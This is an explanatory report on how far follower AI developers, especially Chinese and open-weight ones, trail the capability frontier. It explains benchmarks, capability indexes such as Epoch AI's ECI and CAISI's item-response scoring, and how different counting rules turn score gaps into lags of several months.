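# How Far Follower AI Developers Trail the Capability Frontier

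## What does it mean to trail the AI frontier?

A few companies, in recent years mostly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the strongest general-purpose AI models, and others reach a similar level some months later. The *frontier* at a given date is the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached by then. A *follower* is a developer whose best model is below the frontier on that date, and its *lag* is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in data up to December 2025 that US developers had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months.

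The labels describe a company's position on a given date, so they can change. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3, the leading model that spring. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, and xAI became a follower again.

### Benchmarks, indexes and training compute

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. For instance, a score of 74.2 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE means that a model solved 74.2% of the tasks at the first attempt. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which somebody writes a test that separates the current models, developers improve their scores until the best models are all near the top, and people then stop caring about the test. The tests of 2023, which consisted of multiple-choice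 questions, word problems and single-function programming exercises, could no longer distinguish between two leading models of 2026.

A *capability index* partly avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. The two most relevant here are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On the ECI, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later, scores about eight points higher. The Intelligence Index uses a different scale, and Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, periodically replaces the tests in it.

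*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but marks the estimate as speculative because OpenAI does not publish the figure. Training compute differs from the computing power that a company or country owns. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, a comparison of each country's whole stock rather than the compute used to train any one model.

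Finally, the *release date* is the first day outsiders could use a model. It causes considerable difficulty, although it seems the simplest of these quantities.

### Chinese, open-weight and Western followers

Commentary on the lag often conflates Chinese developers, developers of *open-weight* models, and Western companies whose *closed* models score below the best. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters (the "weights"). Customers can reach a closed model only through the developer's own app or programming interface. The first group is based on nationality and the second on how models are distributed, so a model can belong to both or neither.

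| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Max, Qwen4-Max |
| Western developer | gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4, Amazon Ergo, Mistral Large 4 | At the top: Claude Fable 5.2. Below it: Mistral Medium 3, Muse Spark |

The gap between China and the United States is easy to confuse with the gap between open and closed models. The two have closely resembled each other because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier US models are closed. But this is a commercial practice, and it may be weakening. On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, its new flagship, without releasing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships, though Epoch AI already lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only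 through Alibaba's interface. *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026) reports that less than three weeks after the Qwen4-Max launch, the company released the weights of a smaller sibling that people can run on their own machines, so Alibaba is both a closed and an open developer. If more Chinese companies withhold the weights of their flagships, the measured lag of open-weight models could lengthen without any Chinese laboratory having slowed down.

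Conversely, many open-weight models are not Chinese. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. In Epoch AI's May 2026 figures, it scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI was still not a follower, because the term depends on a developer's best model, and OpenAI had chosen to give away a weaker model than the one it sold. Google does the same with its Gemma family. Amazon, which released Ergo as an open-weight model in December 2026, is in a different position. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beats every other US open-weight model on all seven of the coding benchmarks reported, but that the newest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI stay well ahead on Amazon's internal tasks.

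Even the best open-weight model is usually some way behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

Western closed followers get the least attention because both popular statistics leave them out. Mistral, a French company, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 as a closed model about twelve ECI points below o3. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, scored 155.1, compared with 157.7 for OpenAI's month-old GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each model includes the other's score, so the index does not show whether Meta was a follower that month. Western closed followers may also be well ahead of other followers. In late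 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* placed Meta, along with OpenAI and Google, above the best Chinese model on the Intelligence Index.

### Compute, score and months

There are three common ways to say how far back a follower is.

*Compute.* The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5.

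Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, a *score gap* of 18 points.

The gap can also be measured in months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the same two models on 3 December 2026 and found that a closed model had first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1.

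The time lag and the score gap measure different things, so two followers with the same lag can have very different gaps. Suppose the frontier stands at 100 in January and a follower reaches 100 in June, a lag of five months. If the frontier has meanwhile risen to 103, the score gap is 3 points. If a new model has just raised it to 120, the gap is 20 points, but the lag is still five months. Similarly, in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by nine points.

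The lag in months also depends on the date it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka's lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Lags quoted "at release" are therefore shorter than lags quoted "as of today", and it is unclear from many headlines which is being used.

A gap in points applies only to one edition of one index. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, the Progress Index, which the company designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, so the 18-point gap becomes 31 points. On the other index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 in late 2026 does not mean that it is weaker than GLM-5.2, which scored 51 in June, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between. Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of every other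 open-weight model.

Compute diverges most from the other two measures. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out five months later. Grok 4 therefore used roughly 120 times as much compute, yet the two models are within one ECI point of each other. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but it could be off by a good deal without changing the conclusion. Methods improve, so a developer who trains later gets more out of each operation, and a follower can also learn from the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called *distillation*. Compute is also less practical as a measure because Epoch AI gives no estimate for recent closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

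Whether a model trails the frontier, and by how much, also depends on the test. Amazon reports that Ergo beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, by 74.2 to 71.3. Alibaba's charts, however, give Opus 5.5 a 74.2 on DeepSWE, so who runs the test, and on which version, can matter as much as a small lead. On tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training data, Opus 5.5 won by 85.3 to 65.4. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the pattern is general and that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

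The lag also varies by subject. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On long, multi-step exercises it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI's average for general capability in early 2026 was four months, while the findings listed in its *Open-weight models* include a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capability in October. Any single number for "the lag" depends on several choices, including the *matching rule* that decides when a follower counts as having caught up.

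### The models that laboratories keep back

All of these measurements concern the public frontier. Epoch AI can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and it warns that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system from May 2026, as "unreleased", without a score. Raschka's method is stricter because it counts a closed model only if the public can use it.

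A model can also be publicly announced but available to almost nobody. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, but the version that Epoch AI scored came out on 16 April 2025. Measuring from the announcement instead of the release adds 117 days to the lag of every follower that later matched o3, which is a large difference when lags run to a few months.

Unreleased models could make the public estimate of the gap too small or too large. If leaders hold back more than followers do, the true gap is larger than the public one, which is what worries Epoch AI. But followers have internal models too, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached their scores earlier in private. Nobody outside the companies can measure which effect is larger.

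The date to use depends on the risk in question. Who first has a dangerous capability depends on the internal frontier, and public lags are weak evidence of that. If the concern is when anyone can run such a model without supervision, the relevant date is when a developer publishes the weights, because it cannot take them back.

### Why the number matters

Much of the interest in the lag comes from the debate about slowing down AI development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that any slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes. On this view, a country that slows down by more than its lead loses it. Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies AI in China, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. She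 suspects that more precise measurement would not produce one, because she thinks the fear of losing a race influences how large a lead people want more than any benchmark does.

The size of the gap also matters for rules on AI models. Many developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Some of these frameworks set weaker requirements for models that do not advance the frontier. Some laws draw a similar line by training compute, though compute is only loosely related to capability. Governments also distinguish models by type of access. The White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but so far leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

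The case for going easier on followers is that another developer has already released a model of the same capability, so one more adds little risk. This argument weakens the closer the follower is, and the exemption may remain after the facts that justified it have changed. 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones and concludes that people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI today to come from China in about half a year.

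## How is a lag in months calculated?

Most published lags are calculated in two steps. An analyst first combines many test results into one score per model, then finds the date when the frontier was at the follower's score. The second step gets less attention, but for one Chinese model discussed below, it changes the lag from five months to more than eight.

### Scoring models like exam candidates

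A model that solves 40% of a hard test may be stronger than one that solves 60% of an easy test, and the models of 2023 and 2026 have few tests in common. Psychologists had the same problem comparing students who sat different exams. They addressed it with *item response theory* (IRT), which estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI uses IRT with AI models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the questions.

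CAISI uses the simplest version, which statisticians call the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task has an even chance. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73% and two more raise it to 88%, while one unit less lowers it to 27%. CAISI starts from a grid of which models solved which tasks and searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit the grid best.

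In this version, if two models attempt the same tasks, their estimated abilities depend only on the weighted number of tasks each one solves, not on how hard those tasks were. Difficulty matters when models have attempted different tasks. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on only part of a set of 285 hacking challenges, then used IRT to estimate that it would score 32% on the whole set.

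Without weights, the benchmark with the most tasks would dominate the fit. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists 489 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and 30 questions in the mathematics test OTIS-AIME. So for DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally.

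That removes one imbalance but creates another. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on three mathematics benchmarks but only one of abstract reasoning, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, which therefore counted for about as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. DeepSeek's model nearly equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved only 46% of the puzzles, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. Equal weight for every benchmark would probably have put DeepSeek closer to the frontier. Any weighting requires a judgement about how much each skill matters, such as solving puzzles compared with hacking. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 two months later, none of the fifteen benchmarks it used tested abstract reasoning, so the two Chinese models were not tested on quite the same skills.

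### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where a model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance of success is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9.

In May 2026 CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. If DeepSeek's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's is 61%. If it is 90%, GPT-5.5's is 99%, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

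The benchmark results show a much smaller gap than the factor of 14. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking challenges and DeepSeek solved 32%, which gives GPT-5.5 about five times the odds. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 78% and 44%, or between four and five times the odds. The gap is smaller partly because the factor of 14 applies to a single task of a given difficulty, while a benchmark also includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which bring their averages closer together. The formula also assumes the same factor in every domain, but on SWE-bench Verified GPT-5.5 had only one and a half times the odds. The 460 points are a compromise between domains where DeepSeek was far behind and domains where it was almost level.

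To convert points to months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It draws one straight trend line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, counting a model as frontier if it surpassed every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which was about eight months when DeepSeek V4 Pro came out. CAISI also said DeepSeek V4 Pro most resembled GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

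These two readings happened to agree, but they could have differed. Two trend lines are rarely parallel, so the gap between them usually depends on the date of measurement. In the later assessment, CAISI fitted the lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because frontier models began to support reasoning then. A different starting point would change their slopes.

If GPT-5 stood at about 800 on this scale, the American frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. That margin covers only statistical error, and the choice of tests can change the lag by months.

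### How Epoch AI builds its index

CAISI runs its own tests and gives every model the same budget and tools. Epoch AI covers far more models but doesn't control how most of its results are produced, because it combines its own test runs with independent leaderboards and developers' reports. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI draws on 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them. A chain of these overlaps connects the tests of 2023 to those of 2026, so GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 can be placed on the same scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and Epoch AI wrote with members of DeepMind's safety team.

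The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve as CAISI, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks and with one more parameter. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the formula is

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, an earlier set of the visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50% on either. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To get from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

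The effect of an ECI point on the odds therefore varies by benchmark, while a CAISI point multiplies them by a fixed factor. By Epoch AI's formula, a lead of eight ECI points multiplies the odds by about 5.4 on ARC-AGI and by 1.9 on WeirdML.

The fit determines how much each benchmark counts by estimating its slope and how far real scores scatter around its curve. Benchmarks with steep slopes and little scatter have the most influence. This avoids CAISI's problem of choosing weights, but if a benchmark measures something the others do not, its scores will not line up with the rest, and the fit will treat much of the disagreement as noise. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, which matters for followers that concentrate on programming, for instance. Epoch AI also publishes indexes for single subjects. Its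 *Domain-specific ECI* explains that for these, Epoch AI normally keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the tests in that subject.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI reports each score as the average of a range of plausible values, along with a 90% interval. To get a score, a model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, because results near the floor or ceiling are little help in judging how strong the model is.

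Since Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, a new result for one model can shift the others. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 in the table Epoch AI published with its lag estimate in May 2026, and 151.00 in a table from later that year. Meta's Muse Spark fell further, from 155.11 to 152.56. These changes are small, but a lag in months can depend on which of two models is a fraction of a point ahead.

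### When has a follower caught up?

Epoch AI's May estimate is the average of the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI at that point and found the most recent date on which the leading frontier model was not significantly better than it. The lag for that day is the number of days between the two dates.

The word "significantly" makes a large difference to the result. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so it uses the bootstrap to estimate how they might have varied. It repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the whole index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. The two scores are always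 compared within the same recalculation, because some recalculations raise or lower every model's score without changing which of the two is better.

The 5 per cent tolerance is generous, since a model that scores below the frontier model in 94 out of 100 recalculations still counts as having caught up. The average lag is four months under this rule, and six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must be strictly higher than the frontier model's.

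Z.ai's GLM-5.1 illustrates a good reason to allow some tolerance. It came out on 7 April 2026 and scored 149.94 in Epoch AI's May table, 0.06 points below GPT-5. If the lag is measured from when a closed model first reached the follower's score, it starts with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and comes to eight months. In the later table GLM-5.1 scores 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version from October 2025. The lag then starts with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and comes to 4.6 months. A correction of less than one point removed more than three months from the lag, even though the model was the same. A rule that ignores differences too small to measure is less prone to such jumps, but it will still produce some when a score crosses the 5% threshold.

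But the tolerance always favors the follower. If a follower has few or inconsistent test results, its score will vary a lot between recalculations, so it will beat stronger models more often and its lag will look shorter. If Epoch AI instead required the follower to win in 95% of recalculations, the lag would presumably be longer than six months. It therefore seems better to read four months as the shortest lag the data allow and six as a best guess. Someone worried about followers catching up early might reasonably plan around four.

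Epoch AI has also changed how it estimates uncertainty. Kimi K2.6's interval narrowed from 148–159 in May to 149–153 in the later table. Some of the earlier width came from uncertainty about the scale as a whole, which the pairing cancels out. If the rest of the narrowing carries over to comparisons between two models, the same 5% rule would now produce a lag closer to the best guess.

Other analysts use no tolerance. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb measured the lag from the earliest date any closed model reached the follower's score or higher. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* doesn't use an index. For each of 17 benchmarks, it sets a series of thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024,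 passed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 then passed on 20 January 2025, and each counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

The 4.3-month lag can be assigned either to September 2024, when the gap opened, or to January 2025, when it closed. *How far behind are open models* uses the later date. Policymakers would prefer to know how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, but that can't be measured until followers catch up. If an analyst dated each lag from when the gap opened, the data for recent months would include only the gaps that followers had already closed, which are the short ones, and the lag would seem to be shrinking even when it was not.

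Using the later date produces some odd-looking results. On one benchmark, the threshold method gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a lag of around ten months, even though the model as a whole was less far behind. Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to close that gap, so its lag includes the full time the gap had been open.

The threshold method's developers acknowledge that the first model to pass a threshold is often one that had a lucky run. Benchmark organisers usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky and tend to pass early, which makes the measured lag too long. Organisers also leave out some models entirely, so for every threshold somebody has to judge whether a missing model would have passed first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and the human analysts overruled it in several cases.

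### Kimi K2.6 under four rules

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and its score of 151.60 made it the best open-weight model on the ECI. In Epoch AI's May table, GPT-5 (released 7 August 2025) scores 150.00, Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) scores 153.45, and GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader on the day Kimi K2.6 came out, scores 157.73. Kimi K2.6 falls between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag depends on how the calculation treats the gap between those two models.

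| Rule | Clock starts | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 beats | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| Straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | about 24 September 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Score gap to GPT-5.4 Pro, divided by the frontier's speed | (none) | 5.3 months |
| Release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model with a higher score | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |

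The first rule gives the age of GPT-5, the model that Kimi K2.6 has overtaken. It exaggerates the lag, because Kimi K2.6 is somewhat better than GPT-5. The last rule, yaroslavvb's, understates the lag, because Kimi K2.6 has not reached Gemini 3 Pro. The straight line assumes that the frontier climbed steadily between the two releases. The public frontier rises in steps when a company releases a model, although progress inside the laboratories may well be smoother. The rule based on the score gap uses a speed of 14 points a year.

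The 8.4-month lag also depends on which closed models are listed. The later table includes GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, with a score of 150.29. Kimi K2.6, now at 151.00, also beats that score, so the first rule counts from a date two months later and the lag falls to 6.4 months.

Epoch AI's tolerance could bring the lag below five months. The May intervals for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly overlap, so Kimi K2.6 may well have beaten Gemini 3 Pro in more than 5% of the recalculations. We can't tell from the intervals alone, because the test uses paired scores. If it did, and if the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro (released 11 December 2025), was significantly better, the lag at Kimi K2.6's release would be 4.3 months.

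These are all lags on the day of a release, while Epoch AI's average also includes the days between releases, when the lag grows. Under the last rule in the table, the lag was 8.4 months on 19 April 2026, because the best open-weight score was still just below GPT-5's. It dropped to 5.0 months the next day, when Kimi K2.6 came out, and had grown to 6.3 by 28 May, when Epoch AI's period ended.

### Turning points into months

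If the frontier rises steadily, the lag is roughly the score gap divided by the frontier's speed in points per year. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points, the average that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, corresponds to a lag of about 7 months at 14 points a year and about 16 months at 6.

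The lag in months can fall when the frontier speeds up, even if followers remain just as far behind in capability. Likewise, if frontier progress slowed to a third of its present speed and the gap in points stayed the same, the lag would triple.

Epoch AI's reported gap of 8 points and lag of four months do not fit this conversion well. Together they would imply a frontier moving at 24 points a year. In the later table, the frontier did move that fast for about two months in late 2025, but it rose at only about 18 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro in December to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The tolerance probably accounts for most of the difference, because the four-month lag includes it while the score gap uses best estimates throughout. The stricter lag of six months is much closer to the seven that the conversion gives. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, *open weights vs closed weights models*,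 has a larger mismatch of the same kind, with a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

The conversion also assumes that a point represents the same gain everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. If that relationship still held, a follower 8 points behind the leader would have a time horizon about a third as long.

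An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, is more sceptical. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really as large as the step from 85 to 100, and argues that the distances on such a scale come from modelling assumptions. It also calls the underlying quantity, a tendency to score well on benchmarks, a "funhouse mirror" of general capability.

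If the essay is right, it weakens some of the rules above more than others. The first and last rows of the Kimi K2.6 table use only the order of the models, so stretching or squeezing the ECI scale without changing that order would leave the 8.4 and 5.0 months the same. The straight line, the division by speed and CAISI's trend lines all require meaningful distances between scores. This is a reason to prefer months to points when the two disagree, although the order of the models still depends on which benchmarks go into the index.

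### Why percentage gaps mislead

Newspapers often report the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. The best-known example comes from Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2026. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7%, according to the machine-written summary printed with Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

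The ratings are in Elo points, and the 2.7% gap is about 39 points. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one side wins a direct comparison, and a 39-point difference corresponds to winning about 56% of the time, a modest but real lead. The percentage is a poor measure of this lead because an Elo scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the figure to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to more than 8%, but neither would change the outcome of any comparison.

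The 39-point gap can be roughly converted to months. According to the same summary, DeepSeek-R1 had 1,400 points in February 2025 and trailed o1 by 0.4%, which puts o1 at about 1,406. If o1 was at or near the top of the leaderboard then, and the scale has not shifted since, the leading score rose by about 97 points in 13 months, or 7 to 8 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months. This is a crude estimate from two dates, but it is in the same range as the lags Epoch AI measured for open-weight models, and very different from the headline's "near-parity".

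Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, reached a similar number by a different method. Its analyst Robert Lea wrote on 5 October 2026 that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). He used scores from LiveBench, a test of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4.

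This scale has a meaningful zero, but scores cannot go above 100. Anthropic's model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1, a gap of about 3%. Measured by points lost, 16.6 against 18.9, DeepSeek's model did about 14% worse. As the best models approach the maximum, the gap between them and the followers shrinks even if the followers learn nothing that the leaders did not already know. The fall in the gap from 15% to 3% probably reflects some real progress by DeepSeek, which The Business Times places sixth in the world on LiveBench that September. The test may also have become too easy for the leaders, and the percentages cannot separate the two effects.

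A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware found an 18-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is a gap of 28%, about nine times Lea's 3%. The models were different, but most of the difference comes from how the two scales are built. The larger percentage does not correspond to a longer lag. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release was about two months, while Stanford's 2.7% converts to about five months by the rough method above.

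## Has the gap to Chinese and open-weight models closed since 2023?

The lag fell from more than a year to about four months between 2023 and January 2025. Estimates since then range from two to nine months, but their tests and counting rules differ too much to tell whether the gap is still closing.

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no Chinese or open-weight model matched it for more than a year. Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2023, scores 113 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, compared with 126 for GPT-4. On GPQA Diamond, a four-choice test of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI measured 25% for Llama 2-70B, the score expected from guessing, and 33% for GPT-4.

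When followers caught up with GPT-4 depends on how close a score must be to count as a match. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Epoch AI treats that as a match because the difference is not statistically significant, which gives a lag of about 14 months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, passed GPT-4 after 16 months. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones, though the lag ranged from 6 months on GPQA Diamond to 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

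Much of that year reflects how far ahead of everyone GPT-4 was. Anthropic, a closed rival, first matched it with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored only about two points higher than GPT-4. When the frontier doesn't move, a follower's lag grows by a month every month, even as the follower narrows the gap in points.

The gap nearly closed for seven weeks in the summer of 2024. By Epoch AI's rating, Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, from 23 July until 12 September, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Around the end of the year, OpenAI's o1 led the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview. On the same hard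 mathematics problems, R1 scored within 2 percentage points of o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days after R1.

A tracker by yaroslavvb instead puts the peak lag of open-weight models at 9.8 months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 had only just reached the level of Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scores more than five points higher than Claude 3 Opus, and the same counting rule gives it a lag of 3.4 months. The results differ because yaroslavvb applied a 2026 edition of the Intelligence Index to every model, including old ones that can solve few of its hard tasks. The tracker's creator warns that the order of the 2023 models at the bottom of the scale is noisy. Cloutier and colleagues object to this practice in general because they think every benchmark belongs to the era that produced it. For 2024 the ECI is probably the better guide, since it includes tests from that time.

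### Epoch AI's three averages

Epoch AI has published three average lags since the 2024 report. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). The gap in points was 7, with an interval from 0 to 14. Using data up to December 2025, it estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. The third average, from May 2026 and analyzed in the previous section, was four months and 8 points for open-weight models, or six months without the statistical tolerance.

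The first two averages cover almost the same years, and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet one average is twice the other. Part of the difference comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which closed the gap for open-weight models in 2024 but is American. More of it probably comes from how Epoch AI calculated the averages. It averaged the lag over levels of the ECI for the October estimate, but over days for the comparison between China and the United States. The wait for a model to match GPT-4 lasted 14 of the 34 months between January 2023 and October 2025 but involved only a few points on the scale, so it counts for much more in an average over days than in one over levels.

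The May 2026 average also runs over days, so its four months are not directly comparable with October's three. Epoch AI describes the newer gap as slightly larger, but four months is well inside the October interval, and the two calculations cover different periods, one of nearly three years and one of five months. The two figures give no good reason to think the gap grew or shrank.

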